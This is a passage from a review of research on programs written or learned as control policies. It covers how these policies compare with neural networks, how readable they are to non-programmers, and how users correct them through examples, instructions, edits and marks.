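CQL is a weak baseline because it learns from recorded data and cannot try out actions in the environment. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed, since Mania, Guy and Recht showed in 2018 that random search over a table of weights like W, with no language model, can compete with reinforcement learning on MuJoCo's locomotion tasks.

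The result is also hard to edit. For HalfCheetah, the model wrote 14 features with helpful comments, such as "forward velocity (drives reward)". But W has 6 × 14 = 84 weights, and every feature affects every motor, so making the stride gentler is as hard as it would be with a small neural network.

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use fewer numbers and so get more readable programs. A fairly small language model writes a complete program, software replaces every number in it with a blank, and a search tries 100 sets of values for the blanks. The best program for swinging a pendulum upright amounts to this:

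```
if the pendulum is more than 27.6 degrees from upright: push the way it is swinging
else: push by 9.437 × sin(angle) − 2.746 × speed
```

Anyone who has pushed a child on a swing can understand the first line. Fitting the numbers separately, instead of letting the language model choose them, raised the score on this task from 533 to 591. On a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, it raised the score from 34 to 153.

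However, the search selects programs only by score, so it can leave in code that makes no sense. In a task where a cup must catch a ball, the best program moves the cup sideways only if its horizontal distance from the ball exceeds −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true. The language model probably introduced the number as a tolerance, and the search disabled it by making it negative. A careful reader would notice this, but one who took the number for a working tolerance would misunderstand how the cup moves.

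### A wider comparison with networks

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) makes the broadest of these comparisons, covering 19 tasks. For each task, Gemini 3 Pro received the inputs, actions and reward function as Python code. In each round it wrote ten programs, then received the results of the best one before the next round. The paper compares these programs with the best network produced by several reinforcement learning algorithms.

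The programs matched or beat the networks on 15 tasks, and on 11 they needed less than a tenth as much practice. The 15 include two random grid worlds that neither the programs nor the networks solved, so 13 is a fairer count. In simulations of insulin dosing and motorway traffic, sets of simple rules outperformed PPO.

Networks did better overall on the six MuJoCo tasks. Programs did well on Meta-World, another set of robot tasks, where an action specifies how far to move the gripper instead of how much force to apply to a joint. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill infer that language models struggle when the actions are hard to reason about in words. But Gemini also had to choose the numbers in its programs, and work by Bosio and colleagues suggests that fitting them separately would have helped. None of these three studies compares programs with fitted numbers to well-trained networks on the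 MuJoCo tasks, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

The comparison is also uneven because the networks start from nothing, while Gemini was trained on a great deal of text about robots, insulin and mazes. In one case it reproduced a maze's layout from public documentation, and the researchers replaced that maze with their own. This prior knowledge is a good reason to use a language model if someone just wants a working controller, but it means the results provide little evidence about whether programs are easier to learn than networks when nobody knows anything about the task beforehand.

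Some of the winning programs are also awkward to correct. In the random grid worlds, Gemini wrote planning algorithms that recompute the route at every step. These programs contain no line such as "turn left at the second wall", so a user who dislikes the route has to change the planner's costs or goal.

### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Researchers have long claimed that programs *generalise* better than neural networks, meaning they keep working in situations unlike those they learned in. Three studies supplied much of the evidence. The racing programs by Verma and colleagues finished four new tracks on which networks crashed. Trivedi and colleagues found that LEAPS's programs for climbing stairs and escaping mazes, learned on grids of at most 12 by 12, still got perfect scores on grids of 100 by 100, where networks scored almost nothing. In 2020, Inala and colleagues reported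 that their learned programs for getting out of a parking space worked in tighter spaces than those used in training.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the neural networks had lost for reasons unrelated to being networks, and reran all three tests.

**Driving.** Their hunch was that the programs survived new tracks because they drove slowly. They trained networks with a reward that makes speed less attractive. For a car pointing straight along the track, it simplifies to

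reward = speed × (β − distance from the middle)

The original reward has β = 1. If the edge of the track is at distance 1, going faster then pays anywhere on the road. With β = 0.5, it pays only in the middle half, and a car that has drifted wide does better to slow down. In the table, the times are in minutes and seconds, and the fractions show how many of the cautious networks finished each new track:

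| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (practice) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (practice) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

So networks can generalise here, and those trained on Aalborg did so while driving faster than the program. On G-Track-1, however, the cautious networks were slower than the program, yet some still crashed on new tracks that the program finished, so slowness can't be the program's only advantage. The cautious networks were also unreliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg.

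**Karel.** A Karel program can only sense the cells next to the robot, but one of the 2021 networks saw the whole grid. A network built for a small grid can't take a large one as input, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained this one from scratch on large grids. Its score of zero there shows that it failed to learn the large task, although the score has often been counted as a failure to generalise.

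A second 2021 network had the same narrow view as the programs, plus a built-in memory that makes training harder. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network without the memory and told it the robot's last action. That one extra fact matters on a staircase, where a robot going up and a robot going down can see exactly the same thing. These are the average scores on small grids, followed by those on grids of 100 by 100:

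| Task | LEAPS program | 2021 network with memory | 2025 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The new network beat or equalled LEAPS's programs everywhere, which shows that the gap reported in 2021 came largely from the choice of network and inputs. It doesn't show that networks generalise better than programs, because LEAPS is no longer the best way to find Karel programs.

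**Parking.** The result was mixed. The networks got out of 86 percent of the parking spaces like those they had practised on, but only 18 percent of the tighter ones. The programs got out of 26 percent of the familiar kind and 16 percent of the tighter ones, so their success rate fell much less, but it was low to begin with. The few programs that really solved the problem also solved it for tighter spaces. Two of the 30 programs got out of every space in both tests, and none of the 15 networks did.

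Rajabpour and colleagues think that programs have benefited mostly from reading few inputs. A robot that sees only the nearest cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. It can't learn to rely on an accidental feature of the small grid. A restricted language imposes this narrow view automatically, whereas the designer of a network has to choose it. This explanation also fits the decision trees in the first section that came to depend on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

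They also suspect that the racing programs generalised partly because the search was bad at maximising reward. A better search might find a program that takes every bend of the practice track at full speed but crashes on a different track. If so, programs may seem less robust as these search methods improve.

To show how programs and networks differ, Rajabpour and colleagues propose tasks that need an organised memory, such as a *queue*, a list from which a program takes the oldest item first. One example is a maze with corridors so wide that following a wall no longer works, and the robot must track where it has been. A language model wrote a program that uses a queue to explore outwards from the start until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze at the practice size of 20 by 20 and at 100 by 100. Networks with a built-in memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 on average at both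 sizes.

This test repeats the mistake that the paper criticises. Rajabpour and colleagues define the problem so that the robot senses only the cells around it, but the winning program reads the position of every wall and of the goal, and plans the whole route before the robot moves. They acknowledge that the program's method assumes the robot can jump from place to place while it explores. A fair test would give the program and the networks the same view of the maze. The networks also failed on mazes of the size they trained on. They had never learned the task, so their low score on the larger mazes doesn't show a failure to generalise.

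## What makes a program readable to someone who cannot code?

The Karel programs in the last section use phrases such as "turn right" and "the way ahead is clear", so someone who has never coded can guess what most of the lines do. Predicting what the whole program will do is harder. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well a person who has read a model can predict what it will do on a new input. A program's simulatability depends on its wording, its length, how deeply its parts are nested, and how it is presented.

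### Words the reader knows

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled decision trees from networks that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. One branch amounts to this:

```
if F13 > 0.81 and F7 ≤ 1.97 and F11 ≤ 20.08: take action 7
```

F7, F11 and F13 are three of the 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the picture, and they have no clear meaning. Someone who has played Ms. Pac-Man for years can follow the comparisons but can't judge whether the branch makes sense, because they can't tell whether it is about a ghost or a pellet. Translating the branch into English doesn't help. When the researchers had a language model explain it, the explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs.

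The same method produced a much clearer tree for LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities. One branch fires the main engine if the craft is falling at a speed of at least 0.1 and its rate of turn is no more than 0.02. A reader can see that firing the engine slows the fall, and can disagree with the two thresholds.

Familiar words can still mislead. The tool in *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes Python code to spreadsheet users, using "text" instead of "string" and "average" instead of "mean". But "the item in position 1" meant the second item, because Python counts from zero. The tool therefore adds 1 to each position before showing the description to the user, and subtracts 1 before sending the text back to the language model.

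A program can be hard to read because its language has no word for a key idea. In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis studied how well people understand Karel programs found by hill climbing. One of these programs has to put a marker in each corner of a grid, but Karel has no word for "corner". The program instead uses twelve lines to move, turn and check for walls, and the reader has to work out that this leads to the corners. An "in a corner" primitive would make the program easier to read, but somebody would have to add it to the language.

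### Length and nesting

A shorter program is usually easier to read, but not always. Bashir and colleagues compare ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. The ordinary program for sorting the letters of a text takes 16 lines, while the contest entry takes four.

Nesting, which means putting loops and conditions inside one another, can make even a few simple lines hard to follow. This program is for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each player commands workers and soldiers:

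```
for each unit:
    build a barracks
    for each unit:
        attack the closest enemy
```

In this language, a unit keeps the first order it gets in a turn. The inner loop runs as soon as the first unit has had its chance to build, and it orders all the others to attack. By the time the outer loop reaches the second unit, that unit is already attacking, so only the first one ever gets to build. A non-programmer could understand each of the four lines and still get the strategy wrong, because it is natural to assume that every worker tries to build before anyone attacks.

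### One program in four forms

Bashir and colleagues also print a program that searches a maze for a marker. This is the code, with Karel's commands written as ordinary phrases:

```
while there is no marker here:
    if the right is clear:
        turn right
    else:
        while the front is not clear:
            turn left
    move
```

The code specifies everything the robot will do, but it does so partly through indentation. "Move" lines up with "if" and "else", so the robot moves after either of them. A reader who doesn't know this rule may think "move" belongs to the "else", and that the robot turns right without moving.

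A flow diagram replaces the indentation with arrows:

```
Marker here?  -- yes --> stop
     | no
Right clear?  -- yes --> turn right --> move --> back to the top
     | no
Front clear?  -- yes --> move --> back to the top
     | no
 turn left --> back to "Front clear?"
```

Someone with no training can follow this with a finger. But it takes more room than the code, and the arrows of a long program soon get tangled. As with the code, the reader has to work out where the robot will end up.

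GPT-4 wrote a plain-English summary of this program. Shortened, it runs roughly as follows:

```
Karel looks for a marker. It turns right whenever the way to the right
is clear. If the right is blocked, it begins turning left until the way
ahead is clear. Then it moves forward. It stops when it finds a marker.
```

The summary is the easiest form to read, and it gives the program's purpose, which the code leaves out. But it is vague about when the robot checks each condition. If there is a wall on the right and the way ahead is clear, the code sends the robot straight on, but a reader of the summary could easily think the robot turns left first.

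Finally, a narrated run describes what the robot does in one particular maze:

```
1. No marker here. Wall on the right, clear ahead. Move.
2. No marker here. The right is clear. Turn right and move.
3. Marker here. Stop.
```

A reader can follow a record of a single run without understanding loops. But the record leaves out everything that didn't happen on that run, so if the robot never turned left, the reader would not learn that it can.

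The program works in narrow corridors but can fail in an open room. The robot turns right and moves whenever its right is clear. In an open room, its right is still clear after each move, so it circles the same four squares forever unless one of them has a marker. The summary makes turning right sound like a harmless preference. A reader could find the problem in the code or the diagram, but only by tracing several steps. A narrated run would reveal it almost immediately, but only if the run took place in an open room rather than a narrow maze.

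A tool can also show the program next to what it produces. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people who used such a tool to make interactive maps, half of them nearly new to programming. In one version, participants changed the map with buttons and sliders, and the code changed with it. Making one small change at a time helped them work out which part of the code produced which part of the map.

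### When the summary doesn't match the code

Language models write most plain-English summaries of code, and they sometimes describe what such code usually does instead of what it actually does. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They had a model summarise a program and then, in a fresh session, summarise a version with one small change. People compared the two summaries to see whether they could tell what had changed.

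One program sorts a list, first checking whether the list has more than one item. The researchers changed "more than" to "fewer than", which stops it from sorting anything. GPT-4 still summarised the program as checking for a length greater than 1. Another program was supposed to return the smallest number in a collection. After the researchers made it return the last number, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest.

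On 150 altered versions of programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries revealed the change 49.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3 percent. Some summaries failed because they left out the detail that had changed, not because they said something false. Newer models probably do better still. In one project whose code AI had written, *Between the Commits* (2026) found that 91.1 percent of Claude's explanations of existing code were accurate. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a user who relies on ten such explanations should expect about one to contain a mistake.

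Short policies should be easier to summarise than large programs. In a separate test, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5 percent for single functions to 17.3 percent for the most complicated programs. But learned policies often contain conditions that no person would write. The cup-and-ball program from the last section checks whether a distance exceeds −12.071, which is always true. A model summarising the program might well misreport this check as a tolerance.

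*ReFEree* (2026) lists several kinds of error in code summaries, including wrong names, wrong descriptions of what the code does, and irrelevant additions. A non-programmer can't catch these by looking at the code, but can test a summary by using it to predict what the program will do. In the maze example, the reader could put the robot in a corridor with a wall on its right, decide from the summary what it should do, and run the program. If the robot goes straight on when the reader expected a left turn, either the summary is wrong or the reader has misunderstood it, so it isn't yet safe to rely on.

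### Restating code in words the user can reuse

Liu and colleagues avoided unfaithful summaries by having fixed rules, instead of a language model, turn the code into English. Their Excel add-in works like this:

1. The user types a request, such as "calculate average mission length".
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turns the request into Python, which the user never sees.
3. The software runs the Python and translates it back into numbered steps in English.
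4. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request.

The steps therefore describe what the program did and show the user an example of wording the system understands. Liu and colleagues call this *grounded abstraction matching*.

In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their hours in space and a list of their missions. The steps for the request above amount to this:

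```
1. add a new column for the mission length
2. fill it with the hours in space, divided by how often "STS" appears in the list of missions
```

STS is the label for Space Shuttle flights. The astronaut Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one by Shuttle and one on a Russian Soyuz, so the average should be 1,653.5. The program counts only the Shuttle flight and gives 3,307. That number looks plausible, and nothing in the table marks it as wrong. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell, which shows that something has failed. Anyone who knows that not every mission has "STS" in its name can see the cause of both problems in step 2. The journalist can change the step to count the commas in the list and add one.

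To check the wording, Liu and colleagues gave the steps back to Codex and compared the new program's output with the original's. The outputs matched about 85 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches may have come from Codex misreading accurate steps rather than from errors in the steps. Either way, a user who resubmitted the steps unchanged would sometimes have got a different answer.

In a study of 24 people, half used this tool and half used a version that gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group that saw the restated code averaged about 33 minutes and the other group about 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of attempts didn't differ significantly either.

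Seeing the program's steps helped people deal with mistakes. One task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but the program looked for games held in New Orleans. One participant saw "Host City" in the steps and knew immediately that it should be "Winner". People who saw the steps were also more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it, moving on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, so the study is only weak evidence of how well this would work for non-programmers.

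### Measuring readability with a language model

Bashir and colleagues use a similar round trip to measure how readable a policy is. They give GPT-4 a program and a description of its language, and ask it to explain the program's behaviour in terms a non-programmer could understand. They then give a second copy of the model only this explanation and ask it to rebuild the program. The score, called LINT, is the share of situations in which the original and rebuilt programs choose the same action, averaged over several attempts.

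The account may not use programming jargon or give line-by-line instructions, and a third copy of the model checks this. Without these rules, the first copy could recite the code, or even list a neural network's weights, and the second could reproduce them from that.

To test the score, the researchers made programs harder to read by adding useless code. In one Karel task, for instance, they added instructions for picking up a marker, though the run ends as soon as the robot reaches one. LINT fell as they added more:

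| Programs | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for MicroRTS | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 5 for Karel | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A measure of readability should do this. The result also suggests that removing useless code from learned programs would make them easier to understand, since searches leave some in, such as the Flappy Bird line that has no effect, whatever its number. But the Karel programs scored only 0.33 even before the researchers changed them, because GPT-4 could hardly rebuild three of the five.

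Bashir and colleagues then compared LINT with people's judgements. They recruited 60 people for the MicroRTS programs and 33 for the Karel ones. Participants read a tutorial on the language, rated each program's readability from 1 to 5, and picked the video that showed its behaviour. These are the Karel results:

| Task | Lines of code | LINT | Average rating | Picked the right video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
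| Climb stairs to a marker | 5 | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Find a marker in a maze | 7 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Mark the four corners | 12 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% |
| Put a marker in every cell | 12 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Add a marker to each existing one | 14 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% |

LINT clearly separates the two short programs from the three longer ones, but counting lines does too. LINT also correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.45) than with their understanding, measured by whether they chose the right video (0.20). A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

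The ratings are a poor guide to how well people understand a program. People rated the last program about as readable as the one for corners, but far fewer picked the right video for it. Some participants said they could easily rule out wrong videos for the program that fills every cell, which may explain why so many people matched it correctly even though it had the lowest rating.

In MicroRTS, adding useless code lowered the average ratings from 3.9 to between 3.2 and 3.4. Fewer people picked the right video, but that difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's direct ratings of the programs had almost no correlation with people's ratings in Karel and a slightly negative one in MicroRTS. Making a model use its description of a program is therefore a better test than asking it to rate the program.

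These studies don't settle whether non-programmers can read the programs, because Bashir and colleagues recruited all the participants through the mailing lists of two computing science departments. Participants in the MicroRTS study rated their programming skill at 1.8 on a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), but a beginner on such a mailing list has probably seen a loop before. The LINT score also depends on the model used to calculate it. A stronger model than GPT-4 might rebuild the program for corners perfectly, which would raise the score without making the program easier for a person to read.

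### Measuring size and time

The size and time measures that Kohler and colleagues used in 2025 are even simpler, but they work only if every policy is written out in full, as theirs were. Otherwise a policy can appear as a single call to "predict", with all the arithmetic in a separate library, and policies of very different sizes get nearly the same scores.

A small neural network can be much quicker to read in full than a decision tree, but harder to trace for a single decision. Suppose the tree has ten levels of tests, and the network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and three outputs. The full tree has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. The network consists of seven sums, with 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 20 multiplications, and each decision uses them all.

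Computers multiply about as fast as they compare, but most people can see at a glance whether 0.58 is more than 0.1 and would need a calculator to multiply 30.83 by 0.027. The time a computer takes to run a program therefore probably understates how much easier trees are for people than equations. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people understood trees more easily. Neither run time nor program size reflects vocabulary. Renaming "vertical speed" to "F13" would even improve a program's size score, because the new name is shorter.

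### People reading decision trees

Qian and colleagues tested simulatability directly. They showed 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each. They also recorded how long people took and how much they trusted the tree.

This is the right kind of question, but the materials make the answers hard to use. The published tree first tests F13, but the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12 instead, so nobody could answer them with that tree. The researchers also cut the published tree to three levels to make it legible, but measured the game performance of the full tree. Someone who understood the short version perfectly could still be wrong about how the full tree plays. Because the features have no meaning, even a perfect score would show only that people can compare numbers and follow branches.

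Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied decision trees with meaningful labels. Participants worked with a computer-controlled robot in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The researchers wrote two small trees for the robot by hand, each with only four possible outcomes. The robot used one to guess what the human was doing and the other to choose its own next action.

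In one experiment, 48 people watched the game with the trees on the screen, with a short phrase giving only the trees' current outcomes, or with no explanation. The researchers paused the game every two minutes to ask questions. Neither explanation made a significant difference to how well people knew what was happening in the game, but both helped them understand the robot's decisions. Only people who saw the trees predicted the robot's next action significantly better than people with no explanation. Someone who wants to correct a policy needs to be able to make such predictions.

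The results changed when people had to act at the same time. In another experiment, 30 people built a house with the robot as quickly as they could. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. The 17 faster players took longer when they had an explanation, and did worse with both trees on the screen than with only the one that chose the robot's actions. Paleja and colleagues think that reading the explanations took these players more time than it saved.

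So even two tiny trees may be too much to read during a fast task, though they help people who have time to think. It would make sense to show a short phrase while a robot works and the full program when somebody wants to change it. Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see the trees, whether or not the trees helped them. The paper's term "novices" for the slower players refers to their experience with Minecraft, which all of them had played for at least 20 hours, so it doesn't show whether they could code.

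### Can non-programmers spot a mistake?

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, come closest to testing the people this question is about. They recruited marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science, and showed them plain-English accounts of code that an AI had written to analyse sales data. The researchers checked the accounts against the code and corrected them so that they described it accurately. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to look for some, and offered a bonus to those who did best.

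The ten participants in the first survey still missed many serious flaws, and all ten missed some of them. Many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, and most of these marketing professionals didn't notice. When the AI searched for the best advertising budget, it considered only amounts the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

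People noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. This is a problem for learned policies, whose faults are often omissions. The Pong controller in the first section, for example, has no rule for a ball that bounces off the wall. Even an experienced player may read a plain-English version of that program without noticing that the rule is missing.

Presenting the AI's account in separate steps helped people notice one obvious flaw. The AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the account was in paragraphs. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the account was in separate steps. When each step also included two alternatives, only four of nine noticed it, and some participants found the alternatives too technical. On four of the eight tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.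 Because the groups were so small, the evidence for separate steps is promising at best, and it is unclear whether alternatives help.

Programmers have similar trouble. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at a certain point in a program. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations made people more confident but multiplied their odds of a correct judgement by 0.58, which would lower a 70 percent success rate to about 58 percent. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested Python error messages rewritten by a language model. People rated the new messages as more readable, but they didn't reliably get better at fixing the errors.

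Asking people whether they understand a program is therefore a poor way to find out. A better test is to ask them to predict what it will do next, then run it. Several of Virk and Liu's participants similarly asked for charts and concrete results instead of descriptions of the method. For a learned policy, the closest equivalent is a narrated run in a situation the user chooses, such as the open room where Karel goes round in circles.

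## How does a non-programmer correct a learned program?

People who can't code have four main ways to correct a learned program. They can give a new example or demonstration, say in words what should happen, edit a block or a number, or mark the fault on a diagram or in a paused run.

The heating controller from the first section turns the heater on if the temperature is below 19 degrees and it is later than 6 o'clock. The householder starts a new job, gets up at 5:30 and finds the house cold.

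| Channel | What the householder does | What the software still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| New example | Switches the heater on by hand at 5:00 | Whether to change the 6, drop the test of the hour or add a rule |
| Instruction | Says "I get up at half past five now" | What this means for the heater, and which lines to change |
| Direct edit | Changes the 6 to a 5 | Nothing |
| Mark | Clicks on "later than 6" in a diagram and says "earlier" | How much earlier |

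A householder can give an example without reading the program, but the software then has to guess more than it does with a direct edit or a mark. A direct edit removes the guesswork, but the householder has to find the right number first. A mark narrows down where the change belongs, though the householder usually has to add a few words saying what to change.

If a program is made of blocks, users can also edit its structure directly. *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets novices program a small robot by dragging blocks for speech, facial expressions and arm gestures into order. A language model suggests blocks, but the user puts them together.

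SUGILITE, an earlier smartphone system from 2017, let people automate tasks by combining spoken instructions with demonstrations in ordinary apps. They could then inspect and modify the result. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019) presents SUGILITE's successor, PUMICE, which lets users explain what vague words mean. A user who says "when it's hot" might explain that hot means above 30 degrees, and then show PUMICE where a weather app displays the temperature.

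Three recent systems apply these ideas to soccer tactics, driving and robot arms. The next section covers how much their users' corrections helped.

### Talking through a soccer tactic

Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, built a system that learns tactics from soccer players without showing them any code. One tactic is to lure a defender away so that a teammate has room to score. The player teaches it like this:

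1. The player puts on a headset that adds virtual players and a ball to a real lawn, and sets up the scene by pointing and speaking ("Place my teammate here").
2. The player acts out the tactic and explains it aloud, while the headset records video, speech and actions such as passes.
3. Software merges the speech and the actions into one transcript in order of time. "Move to the side" then appears next to the point on the field that the player marked.
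4. A model that handles both text and images receives the transcript, still frames from the video and a list of primitives, and writes a program.

The program is a *state machine*. At any moment it is in one state, here an action such as moving or waiting, and conditions determine when it goes on to another. In plain words, the program for this tactic runs roughly as follows:

```
move to a good spot at either side of the field
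wait until you have the ball
wait until the way to your teammate or to the goal is clear
if the way to your teammate is clear: pass
else if the way to the goal is clear: shoot
```

To find a good spot, the program scores every point on the field for each requirement. It multiplies the scores of requirements joined by "and" and adds the scores of those joined by "or". Suppose a point near the left edge scores 0.9 for a clear passing line, 0.7 for being on the left and 0.1 for being on the right. Its total is 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.72. A point behind the defender that scores 0.2 on all three gets 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.08. The program picks a point at random in proportion to the totals, so it is nine times as likely to pick the first point as the second.

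The player can inspect the program as a flow diagram, with boxes for actions and arrows for conditions, and can click on a box or arrow to read a description of it in words. The player highlights the faulty parts and says what is wrong with them, for instance that there is no need to move towards the goal before shooting.

The other is a narrated replay, in which a virtual player carries out the tactic from varied starting positions and explains each step aloud. The human player can pause the replay, mark an X on the field, say "You should move further to the side", and let it continue.

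Replays are useful because the model often missed what players had shown but not said. One player moved to the side while staying close to the teammate, but mentioned only the side. The resulting program allowed any position on that side, even one far from the teammate. A player who sees this in a replay can mark the right area.

The narration also helps the model find the line of code to change. Each spoken sentence is a line of the program, so the transcript shows which part was running when the player objected. But the model wrote these sentences in advance, and they don't depend on how the conditions work. If the test for a clear passing line were wrong, the virtual player would still say that the passing line was clear.

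To repair a program, the model receives the current version and the player's comments and marks. It is instructed to change only the relevant part, but doesn't always do so. To save time, Kim and colleagues left out the original teaching videos when players commented on a replay, and in two cases the model deleted branches that the player wanted. When one player finished with "Okay, we can stop here," the model treated this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

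### Instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the numbers

In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), users teach a program to drive in a racing game by giving it instructions and demonstrations. The system keeps separate lists of everything the user has said and everything they have demonstrated. The instructions determine the program's structure, and the demonstrations determine its numerical values.

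When the user adds an instruction, such as "slow down before turns", a language model first lists the quantities that matter, then describes the driving strategy in a paragraph of English, plans how the quantities depend on one another, and writes the program. It also guesses starting values for the numbers. The user sees the English paragraph but not the code.

The wording of an instruction affects the structure of the program. One participant asked the car to brake in proportion to its speed before a curve, and the program multiplied the speed by a braking factor. Another asked it to slow down at corners and then return to its previous speed, and that program had one target speed for corners and another for straight stretches.

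InterPReT then fits the numbers to the demonstrations by choosing the set Θ that minimises

Σ ‖a − π(s)‖

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the user did in it, and π(s) is what the program would do there when its numbers are set to Θ. The sum covers every recorded moment, so the fitted program matches the user's driving as closely as its structure allows. A new demonstration changes only the numbers.

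This speed controller, adapted from an example in the paper, shows how the two parts interact:

```
gap = desired speed − current speed
if the gap is above zero: accelerate by 0.01 × gap
if the gap is below zero: brake by 0.01 × the size of the gap
```

With a desired speed of 60 and a current speed of 40, the gap is 20 and the car accelerates by 0.2. If the user changes the 60 to 70, the gap becomes 30 and the car accelerates by 0.3. The change also affects other speeds. At a current speed of 65, the car now accelerates by 0.05 instead of braking by 0.05.

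InterPReT's users make this change in words. One participant simply wrote "Desired speed is 70." But suppose the user has already recorded a demonstration with these three moments:

| Current speed | User's acceleration | Program with 60 | Program with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With 60, the program reproduces the demonstration exactly, so the total error is 0. With 70, it is off by 0.1 each time, for a total error of 0.3. So if the language model writes the 70 as a number to be fitted, training will move it back to 60. More generally, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that if someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, InterPReT treats that slow speed as fast. To get 70, the user would have to record a faster demonstration and delete the slow one.

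The English summary may not reveal the conflict, because the language model writes it before the fitting. The summary could still give the desired speed as 70 when the car is aiming for 60.

The summary does give users words that InterPReT can act on. In one summary, the car aimed for a speed of 25 near a sharp corner, labelled "border=1", and 85 elsewhere. The user then asked for maximum speed if the road was straight or the corner wasn't sharp, adding "border<0.4" in brackets. The next program contained exactly that test. The user had in effect written a condition without learning to code, like the Excel users in the last section who reused the wording of the steps they saw.

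After each new instruction, the language model writes the program's structure again from the full list of instructions, without seeing the previous program. Old instructions therefore still apply, but a good feature that the model added on its own can be lost. For example, if the first program steered gently but nobody had asked for that, the next one might not.

### Opening up a robot's plan

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit individual values. The system controls two robot arms at a table. The user types a task, such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and a language model turns it into a sequence of primitives, using the objects' positions from a camera.

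The primitives come in two levels. "Pick and place" is a high-level primitive, and opening it reveals nine low-level ones:

```
pick and place: cup, into the box
    move, move
    grasp
    move, move, move, move
    release
    move
```

The user can change the values in each step, such as which arm to use and where to move it. While the user edits a position, a red arrow marks it in a simulation of the table. The user can also add steps, change their order or type a new request.

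The simulation models the objects' physics, so the user can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of the box falls in or out. After running the whole plan, the user can click through it one step at a time to find where it goes wrong. The system keeps a history of every version, so the user can restore an earlier one. The real arms move only when the user is satisfied.

Suppose the robot puts a cup too close to a bowl. The request "Move the cup left" leaves unclear how far to move it and whether left means the user's left or the robot's. A new request also produces a new plan, and similar requests sometimes led to different plans, which frustrated several users. Editing the cup's final position avoids both problems because the user specifies exactly where the cup goes and the rest of the plan stays the same. One participant found entering a position much easier than describing it.

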